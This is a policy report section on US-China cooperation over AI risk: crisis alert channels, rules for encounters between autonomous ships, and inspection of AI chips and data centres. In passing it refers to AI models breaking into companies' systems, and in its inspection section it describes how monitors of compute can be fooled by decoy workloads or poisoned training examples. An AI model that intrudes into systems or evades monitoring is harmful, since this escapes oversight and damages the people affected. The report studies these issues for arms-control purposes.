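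The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft took off towards it, and Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. This was easy to believe because Soviet forces in the area could watch what the aircraft did next. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI company's claim that it had shut down its model.

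The link was less useful when one side had something to hide. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and he said publicly that Leonid Brezhnev's reply was untrue. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis channels to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, but Russia kept denying that it had interfered. These exchanges conveyed each government's position quickly, but neither dispute was a misunderstanding that they could clear up.

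American officials have often struggled to get any answer from China during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who would take his calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

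Beijing is reluctant to use crisis channels partly because Chinese officers seldom have authority to discuss a crisis before the political leadership has settled on a position. Some Chinese analysts also argue that these channels make American forces more willing to operate close to China's coast. China has also withheld communication in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military talks, including meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where the two armed forces discuss safety at sea.

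Godek and Elmgren nevertheless take those maritime talks as their model. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The record partly supports them, since the talks resumed in 2024 after a break of more than a year and a half, but the break came when relations were at their worst. They also propose adapting existing military channels for AI accidents in the physical world, although collisions between unmanned ships or aircraft also call for rules of conduct.

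An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by carrying written alerts, which, unlike a telephone call, don't require anyone to answer. Even if officials in Beijing did not want to talk, they could still read that an American model had entered a Shanghai firm's systems and learn which machines to disconnect. Washington would not know whether they believed the alert, but they would have the information.

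### Chip controls and distrust

The channel also has to keep working despite the two countries' rivalry over AI. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept these controls out of the September talks, although Stanciuc notes that Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the question. Washington has since tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

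On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Depending on the final wording, a Chinese company might need permission before sending foreigners technical details about a model that had gone wrong. The two governments could solve this by exempting emergency alerts from their export rules in advance.

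Keeping export controls out of the talks prevents either side from making safety warnings conditional on access to chips, an issue on which neither expects the other to give way. Huxiu notes that China joined the September talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies that month of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. But excluding export controls also means the talks offer China little on the subject it cares about most, so it would lose little by suspending the channel in the next dispute over chips.

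American distrust of Chinese promises goes back further. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to benefit its companies, and they set up a hotline for cybercrime cases. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. In July 2026 a source familiar with the trade talks complained to Axios that China had continued to escalate after repeated American warnings (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026).

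An alert channel needs less trust than a ban on hacking, because a government that never receives an alert is no worse informed than before. It may still feel cheated if it has sent many. All the break-ins described above involved American models, so the United States might at first send far more alerts than it received. That could be because American companies are more open or test more extensively, and Washington would have no way to tell whether China had few incidents or was not reporting them.

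The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Kratsios said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry says it is willing to keep talking to Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. An alert procedure is narrow enough to fit both positions, but a discussion of global rules would probably divide the two governments.

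### The case from unofficial dialogues

Former officials and scholars have done much of the preparation for official cooperation in unofficial talks, where they can explore ideas without committing their governments. In the longest-running series on AI and national security, American and Chinese teams had met 11 times by January 2025, the head of the American team said in a discussion at Brookings (2025). Early on, the participants found they were using the same terms to mean different things, so they wrote a joint glossary. Governments that cannot yet agree on what an "incident" is could do the same.

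A second series of dialogues includes serving officials as well as scholars. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda at the third meeting, in Beijing in August, where representatives of Chinese government agencies met American participants.

Chinese participants in this debate generally make a limited case for cooperation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of CISS, which has taken part in the unofficial talks. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and favours narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. Another expert told the state newspaper China Daily that Washington and Moscow had reduced nuclear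 risks together while competing fiercely, and that cooperation on AI would be "responsible self-protection".

People who join such dialogues tend to believe in them already, and scholars in Beijing cannot promise that an official will read an alert in the middle of the night. But the participants' argument rests more on self-interest than on goodwill. China has as much reason as the United States to avoid a war that starts with a company's badly configured test, and either side can send an accurate warning without giving up any lead it holds.

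The Tsinghua scholar also suggests joint or parallel exercises, which would be an easy way to test whether the channel works. Officials could take one of the 2026 break-ins, imagine that the victim was in the other country, and send an unannounced practice alert. The exercise would not require sharing secrets, and it would show how long each government took to find someone with the authority to reply.

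## Rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft

The United States and China have rules for encounters between their military ships and aircraft, but they wrote them with crews in mind. Both navies now use uncrewed boats and aircraft. In July 2026 a Chinese guided-missile destroyer met a Lightfish, a small uncrewed American boat. *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (Altman and Rogoway 2026) treats the meeting as a preview of disputes to come. The leading proposal for such encounters is to adapt an agreement that the American and Soviet navies made in 1972.

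### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed each other closely and their aircraft made mock attacks. In 1967 warships of the two navies scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan. Washington proposed talks the next year, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required each side to:

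- keep out of the other's formations, and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance from the ships they watch;
- use accepted international signals when manoeuvring close to the other's ships;
- refrain from mock attacks, and from launching objects at the other's ships or shining lights on their bridges;
- approach the other's ships and aircraft with the greatest caution;
- give three to five days' notice of anything likely to endanger ships or aircraft.

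The agreement set no minimum distances. Moscow wanted fixed distances but accepted general rules of conduct on the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question, as Moss explains for the U.S. Naval Institute.

Much of the agreement's value came from how the navies handled complaints. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American crews, sets out the procedure. Crews report a suspected violation at once and, within 15 working days, send a written account with a timeline, a chart of both ships' movements and, if possible, video. The Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché, but under the instruction this is not a diplomatic protest. Officers from both navies then review the cases at a yearly meeting, including any in which the Americans may have been at fault.

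These meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The naval historian David Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The US delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish social events.

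By American accounts, both navies changed their behaviour as a result. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after his officers raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Winkler found that incidents became much rarer and less serious after 1972. The agreement probably contributed to this decline. Better relations might explain the early drop, but Lehman still described incidents as "way down" in 1985, after several years of renewed hostility. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, cautions that almost all the evidence comes from the American side.

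The agreement did not settle disputes over who could sail where. It applies only outside territorial waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to Crimea. The agreement also did not stop Russian pilots from flying dangerously close to American forces after 2014. Moss notes that in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

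### A version for autonomous craft

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the research organisation CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. A captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war" and can drop an instruction that no longer makes sense, but an autonomous boat carries out its program, and its owners cannot foresee every situation it will meet. If it loses its radio link, they may be unable to call it back.

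The agreement would consist mainly of rules for how autonomous craft behave. Each side could check much of the other's compliance without inspections, because it can see whether a boat keeps its distance even though it cannot see the boat's software. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could program armed craft to fire only if fired upon. States could accept this rule more easily for a boat with no crew, since letting the other side shoot first risks only a machine. They would probably abandon the rule once a war began. In the First World War, submarine crews stopped following the old rules on attacking merchant ships because surfacing to obey them was too dangerous.

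There are good reasons to adopt fixed distances for autonomous craft, as the Soviet Union once preferred, because a programmer needs a number where an officer can interpret "greatest caution". Moss points out that radar and satellite navigation have made distances easy to measure. The rule would also have to specify which craft gives way, or a boat could push a rival off course by steering towards it.

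Autonomous craft could also identify themselves as autonomous through paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Horowitz and Scharre see difficulties with this because a state may have reason to send a false signal and many craft switch between levels of autonomy. If a boat broadcasts "autonomous" while an officer steers it, its owner would have an excuse for a deliberate collision. An honest signal could also make a rival act more boldly toward a boat because it knows that nobody is aboard.

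Horowitz and Scharre's most ambitious idea is to keep autonomous craft out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, waters that several states claim, or other countries' exclusive economic zones. Exclusive economic zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from a coast and give the coastal state rights over fish and minerals. Since China and its neighbours have overlapping claims to most of the South China Sea, this rule would exclude American autonomous craft from much of the area they are meant to watch. Horowitz and Scharre concede that agreement is hardest where an accident is most dangerous.

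### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose an American uncrewed boat is listening for submarines at night, 60 nautical miles from a reef that China occupies. A larger Chinese uncrewed vessel has followed it for hours. The American boat loses its satellite link, and ten minutes later the Chinese vessel turns across its bow and tears open its hull. When the link returns, American officers have a position and a few seconds of video, while Chinese officers have a log that records the turn but not the reason for it.

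A malfunction, an order or a hacker could have caused the turn. Chinese headquarters can ask its officers whether anyone gave an order, but engineers may need days to tell a software fault from a false navigation signal. The Americans cannot rule out any of the three, and to them the lost link looks like jamming.

| Possible cause | What the American command does not know | What the Chinese command does not know | Rule that would help |
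|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Whether the Chinese vessel was steering itself | Whether the American boat also swerved | Both vessels broadcast whether a person is steering, and the navies exchange tracks and video |
| Order | Whether an officer meant to disable the boat | Whether the Americans sent the boat to provoke a reaction | Each side declares its minimum distances and gives notice of deployments |
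| Hacking | Whether China jammed the link | Whether the Americans sent false navigation signals | Each side reports interference, and whoever is causing it stops |

The rule on interference has a precedent in a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), the agreement allowed forces to notify the other side of harmful interference with their command networks, and required the side responsible to end it. The rule would not identify a hacker from a third country, but if both navies promptly denied responsibility, they would at least have reason to look for one.

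A declared minimum distance would help most in judging whether the collision was ordered. If China had announced that its uncrewed vessels stay 500 metres from other craft, the collision would be a clear departure that it had to explain. It could blame a malfunction whether or not there had been one. The claim would be more convincing if China also withdrew every vessel of that type until engineers had fixed the fault, because a navy that had ordered the collision would be reluctant to give up those patrols. The first message could go through the new alert channel, but without agreed rules there would be no shared standard for judging either side's account.

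The damaged boat is a more urgent problem, because both navies may send crewed ships to collect it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. Huang's *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes* reports analysts' view that the two countries needed to discuss how to handle such cases. A simple rule would let the owner recover its craft while the other side stayed clear.

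The collision alone would probably not start a war. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States also did not retaliate with force when a Russian fighter struck one of its drones over the Black Sea in March 2023. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The danger is greater when an autonomous craft damages a ship with sailors on board, or when crewed ships confront each other over the wreck.

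### The rules the United States and China already have

The U.S. Department of Defense's 1998 *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, which set up the maritime safety talks, provides only for annual meetings, working groups and special sessions and contains no rules of conduct. Rules of conduct followed in November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane.

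The 2014 rules are voluntary and draw on existing law about collisions, signals and air safety. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, by US Coast Guard captain Zlomek, notes that they deliberately leave aside the main dispute, which is whether foreign forces may operate in a country's exclusive economic zone. A 2015 annex on aircraft applies "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (The Diplomat, 2015) pointed out. A pilot whose mission is to drive another aircraft away could therefore claim to be complying with it.

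These rules may already cover some uncrewed boats. They apply to "military vessels", which include warships and naval auxiliaries. A warship must by definition have a crew. The definition of an auxiliary, which Zlomek quotes, requires only that the armed forces own or exclusively control the vessel and use it for non-commercial government service. A navy's uncrewed boat would seem to qualify as an auxiliary, but one that a contractor runs might not. China has also said that the rules do not bind its coast guard, which is often the force that confronts other countries' ships. Even where the rules apply, some make little sense without a crew. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how a vessel with no one aboard could keep a look-out or rescue people from the sea.

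The record since 2014 is discouraging. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a marked improvement after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules did not change during this time, so instructions from Beijing probably mattered more than the rules did.

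The two militaries are at least holding reviews again. They met in Hawaii in November 2025, where they discussed "typical cases" of encounters, according to CGTN (2025), and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Neither CGTN's report nor Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions uncrewed craft, but the 1998 agreement keeps the details of the talks confidential. The two sides seem to disagree about the purpose of the meetings. Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025) reported that the US military described the April 2025 session as an effort to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions. In Lehman's account of the Soviet reviews, by contrast, both navies had something to correct.

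### Whether safety rules encourage riskier patrols

If encounters become safer, navies may seek more of them. Suppose 100 encounters a year each carry a 2% chance of a collision, which makes two collisions a year on average. Rules that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce that to one every two years, but the gain would disappear if encounters quadrupled. Navies have too few destroyers for such an increase to be plausible, but it is quite possible with uncrewed boats, which are much cheaper.

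China has long objected on similar grounds. It regards American surveillance near its coast as the source of the danger, and rules for conducting that surveillance safely may seem to legitimise it. Beijing resisted an agreement on encounters for years because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries, like the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. American surveillance flights also came up in the talks that produced the 2014 rules, and the Pentagon said the flights would continue, Lincoln Daily News reported. In 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

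This position is weak because withholding rules has not kept the Americans away. They patrolled near China throughout the 16 years in which the two countries had a forum for talks but no rules of conduct. If uncrewed patrols multiply, it will be mainly because the boats are cheap, and it will happen with or without an agreement.

China could still reasonably ask for something in return for making the patrols safer. The end of the Cold War offers a model. After the 1988 rammings, an American admiral agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such missions were needlessly provocative. In 1989 Moscow acknowledged the right of passage, and Washington accepted that it no longer had to keep demonstrating that right. McKinney suggests a similar bargain for the South China Sea. The United States could keep its right to send uncrewed craft anywhere the law allows while quietly limiting how many it sends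 close to Chinese bases.

### How the two countries could start

The United States and China could set rules for uncrewed craft without a new agreement, because their 2014 memorandum lets them add annexes by mutual consent. They added an annex on aircraft within a year. An annex on uncrewed craft could start with rules for keeping a minimum distance, recovering damaged boats and exchanging recorded tracks after a collision.

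Some American arguments against tighter rules have weakened. Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quoted a chief of naval operations who thought the ordinary collision regulations were sufficient, but those regulations fit uncrewed vessels poorly. Pedrozo also argued elsewhere that an agreement like the 1972 one with the Soviet Union would raise the Chinese navy's prestige, but that navy now has more ships than the American one. Zhou Bo, then a Chinese senior colonel, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

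If an annex proves too difficult, the two militaries could try less demanding measures. Publishing how each side tests its military AI, as Horowitz and Scharre suggest, could ease the pressure to rush weapons into service, though it might also help a rival make its weapons more effective. They could also tell each other before an autonomous craft enters a contested area, and answer questions about how it will behave.

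Experience elsewhere suggests that such rules would have only modest effects. India and China had agreed not to use firearms along their disputed border, but in 2020 their soldiers fought there anyway, killing at least 24 men. They fought mostly with clubs and stones, so the agreement may have prevented a deadlier clash.

Either country could also adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft on its own. Experts in a table-top exercise that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should do so even if China refused or broke the rules, Breaking Defense reported. An American boat that reliably keeps its distance is less likely to hit anything, whatever the Chinese vessel does. If the United States published that rule, Chinese officers who saw an American boat break it would also have some reason to suspect a malfunction before suspecting an attack.

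## Inspecting AI chips and data centres

Any agreement to limit AI programmes would depend on inspections, which could show each government how large the other's programme is. Navies can check most rules for uncrewed boats by watching the boats, but a rival looking at a data centre from outside can see only the walls, cooling equipment and power lines, not what the computers are doing. Satellites can already find very large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside them today. But nobody can yet reliably prove what those chips have been computing, or find a small site that a government wants to hide. States have also usually refused the inspections that arms control needs, and their reasons apply strongly to AI.

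### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races pose the same puzzle as war, because both sides could save money by agreeing not to arm. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states seldom reach such agreements because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own government win a war. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

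In their model, a deal requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to the inspected state, which loses that benefit if it cheats and either succeeds or gets caught. Cheating costs 1 and has a 10% chance of quickly producing a weapon worth 100, so the expected gain, before counting the lost deal, is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. To make cheating unprofitable, inspectors must catch at least 39% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of quick success doubles to 20%, they must catch 94%. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% would show the inspecting state how to win a war. A deal is then possible when the chance of quick success is 10%, but not when it is 20%.

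Iraq shows how dangerous the trade-off can be. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. These were good places to hide weapons, but Saddam also relied on them for his safety. He had some reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

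Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could watch under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easy to count. In 1987 the two countries agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles, helped by a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman's cases fit their theory well, although Soviet politics had also changed a great deal by 1987.

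### Why AI is a hard case

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors must look more closely, which exposes many other secrets if the technology is widespread.

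| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: many ways to check an agreement | Warships and aircraft: spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors need close access because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. States accept inspectors because visiting a power station reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the country's armed forces.

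Vaynman and Volpe place AI, cyber weapons and drones in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they add that inspectors of advanced models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. The evidence for the dead zone is limited, however, because 16 of the 24 technologies they classify are in the same group as warships and aircraft, which leaves only eight for the other three groups.

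The argument is also stronger against limits on how states use AI than against limits on the size of AI projects. An inspector can check whether a project is too large without knowing whether its purpose is military or civilian. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and that no economy would yet depend on the result. A government could protect its military secrets by keeping the project separate from the computers that run military AI. They accept that this would change if developers could build superintelligence with much less computing power or spread the work across many sites.

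Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require it to carry digital watermarks or run on distinct hardware. This could help states that want to be open about their weapons, but a government that wanted to hide them could leave the watermark off.

### The size of site that matters

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations, or operations, on data to adjust it. Using the finished model is called inference. Analysts measure a training run by its total number of operations. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, while 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ in the same time.

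*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. The table scales that figure down.

| Total operations | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10²² | 10 | 13 kilowatts |

Each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses about as much power as an average American home. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations therefore means watching for sites that use as much power as a city, or as much as a village if the limit is 10²⁴.

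*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be kept together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But 63 such groups, with chips worth about $30 million in total, would take a month if they could work together over the internet without losing speed.

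As training methods improve, smaller sites also begin to matter. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At these rates, the number of chips needed to do what takes 100,000 today could fall to 1,000 in just over four years at the slowest, or little more than one year at the fastest.

### Tracking chips

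An inspection system would start with a list of advanced chips. Authorities could record each chip when it leaves the factory and whenever it changes hands, then check that the buyer still has it. Barnett explains that this is practical for new chips because a few factories make almost all of them and depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. A government that expected an agreement could also stockpile chips beforehand.

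A nearly complete list of a country's AI chips can still miss too many. If inspectors accounted for 99% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Those chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶, which would give inspectors and spies time to find them.

### Satellites and power use

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. An imagery specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said analysts can track the construction of very large data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding infrared images, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites.

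A government could try to hide a data centre from satellites by building it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that this is feasible but demanding, and that the site would be easiest to detect during construction. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be simpler. Electricity records might reveal a very large hidden site, but small data centres have no distinctive pattern of power use, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A site with 1,000 chips could pass for a small factory.

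At a known data centre, a power meter might show whether the chips are training a model or running one. Training often makes power use rise and fall regularly, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this idea and found that all five kinds of decoy scored as training. One decoy went through every step of training and then discarded the result. Real training in which the chips did not work in step scored only 0.59 and 0.47 on two of the three tests, well below that decoy's likely score of nearly 1. A government could therefore set off false alarms until inspectors stopped trusting the meter, or train models in ways the meter tends to miss.

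### On-site inspection

Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers and compare the building with its declared plans, as nuclear inspectors do. Between visits, cameras could watch the chips, and guards from both countries could check what passes through the gates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that gate monitoring could be ready in less than two years and cited the START nuclear treaty as a precedent.

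*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes many people and cannot run continuously. The strictest version, which is not yet feasible, would combine surprise visits with constant monitoring and destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit and be allowed in. Barnett expects states to resist visits to military data centres, which would be natural places to hide a forbidden project.

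If nothing else convinces a rival, a state could cut the power to its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm this. The inspectors would not need to learn anything about the software. But the state would lose all the income from those chips, so this would suit only an emergency or chips it could spare.

### Chips that record or limit their work

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are being used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used physical readings that Nvidia chips already produce to distinguish training from inference, even when the operator tried to disguise the work. The method depends on protecting the readings from tampering, which is difficult when the party suspected of cheating owns the data centre.

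A monitor can also fail if the operator influences how it learns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a device that measures the electric current flowing into a chip. It learns from examples what declared work looks like and raises an alarm when it detects something else. The device caught hidden training when those examples were complete and clean. When the researchers mixed some training into the examples, the device began to miss hidden training. It still raised no false alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have no sign that anything was wrong.

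A stricter design would make chips stop working unless they received regular digital permits, or prevent them from being connected in large groups. Whoever controlled the permits could then shut down a rival's AI in a crisis. China is already alert to this danger, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any. The United States and China would probably have to design and check such a system together. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant versions exist.

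### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also test whether an operator has described its work truthfully. The operator would divide the work into short segments and record a digital fingerprint of each, a code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would later choose some segments at random, repeat the calculations on a separate computer and compare the results.

The operator cannot know which segments the inspectors will choose, so a small sample can be enough. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the operator recorded 100,000 segments, the inspectors need to repeat only 0.3% of the work. But an operator who falsified only 0.1% of the segments would escape the same check about three times out of four.

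*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a group of chips, which would make it harder to invent a false history afterwards. Inspectors would still need separate methods to judge this evidence. To rerun the work, they would also need the model and its data, so both countries would have to trust a sealed computer that reported only whether the results matched. Neither recording nor rerunning can find chips that the operator never declared.

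### Whistleblowers

People can reveal a hidden project that no instrument would find. The outside world learned the extent of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. A secret AI project would need experts too, and Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable systems. Regular interviews with these researchers might reveal that some had disappeared into government work. Such interviews would become less useful if AI took over much of the research.

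Human sources can also mislead. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials used to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspectors would therefore need to check a whistleblower's claims, usually by visiting the site. Honest sources take great risks. Saddam's son-in-law was killed within days of returning to Iraq in 1996.

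The six methods differ greatly in what they reveal to a rival and in how soon governments could use them.

| Method | What it could give away | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | How much computing power each buyer has, including the armed forces | Practical for new chips, incomplete for those already sold |
| Satellites and power use | Location and size of sites; meters also show when they are busy | In use for large sites, weak for small ones |
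| On-site inspection | Layout, security and weak points | Basic visits possible now, strictest checks not yet feasible |
| Chips that record or limit their work | Patterns of use, and perhaps a way to switch the chips off | Experimental, without proven protection against tampering |
| Rerunning declared work | Models, code and data, unless a sealed computer protects them | Experimental |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the person knows | Available now, but unpredictable |

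### Whether seeing a rival prevents war

The best evidence that watching a rival reduces conflict comes from spy satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. Disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either country had such satellites, and especially if both did. Early and Gartzke wrote for the Lowy Institute that the finding held after they allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

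They think satellites help mainly by making surprise attacks harder. Unlike a human spy, a satellite is still useful when its target knows about it. If a spy finds a weak point in a rival's defences, the spy's government must keep the discovery secret and can use it only by attacking. When both sides can see an advantage, the stronger one can bargain with it instead. This reasoning favours agreed inspections over secret spying, because with inspections each government would know what the other had learned.

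The study does not establish whether satellites caused the peace. For much of the period, the few countries that owned them were powerful and mostly had nuclear weapons, which also discourage attacks. Satellites did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A few weeks earlier, Gartzke and Early had suggested in Good Authority that the loss of surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate, but warned that satellites could not explain his motives. After the invasion, they argued that satellite images were helping Ukraine prepare its defences. A single war does not disprove a finding about averages, but this one shows that a determined leader may attack even when others can see the preparations.

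Accurate information about a rival's forces can also reveal an opportunity to attack. In 1961, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than US officials had feared. This eased their worries about falling behind, but during that year's Berlin crisis, White House officials also studied whether a surprise attack could destroy the small Soviet force, though President Kennedy did not order one. Thirty years later, during the Gulf War, France stopped selling satellite images to Iraq, which gave the United States a temporary monopoly on useful ones. The Federation of American Scientists counts American satellites among the reasons for the victory.

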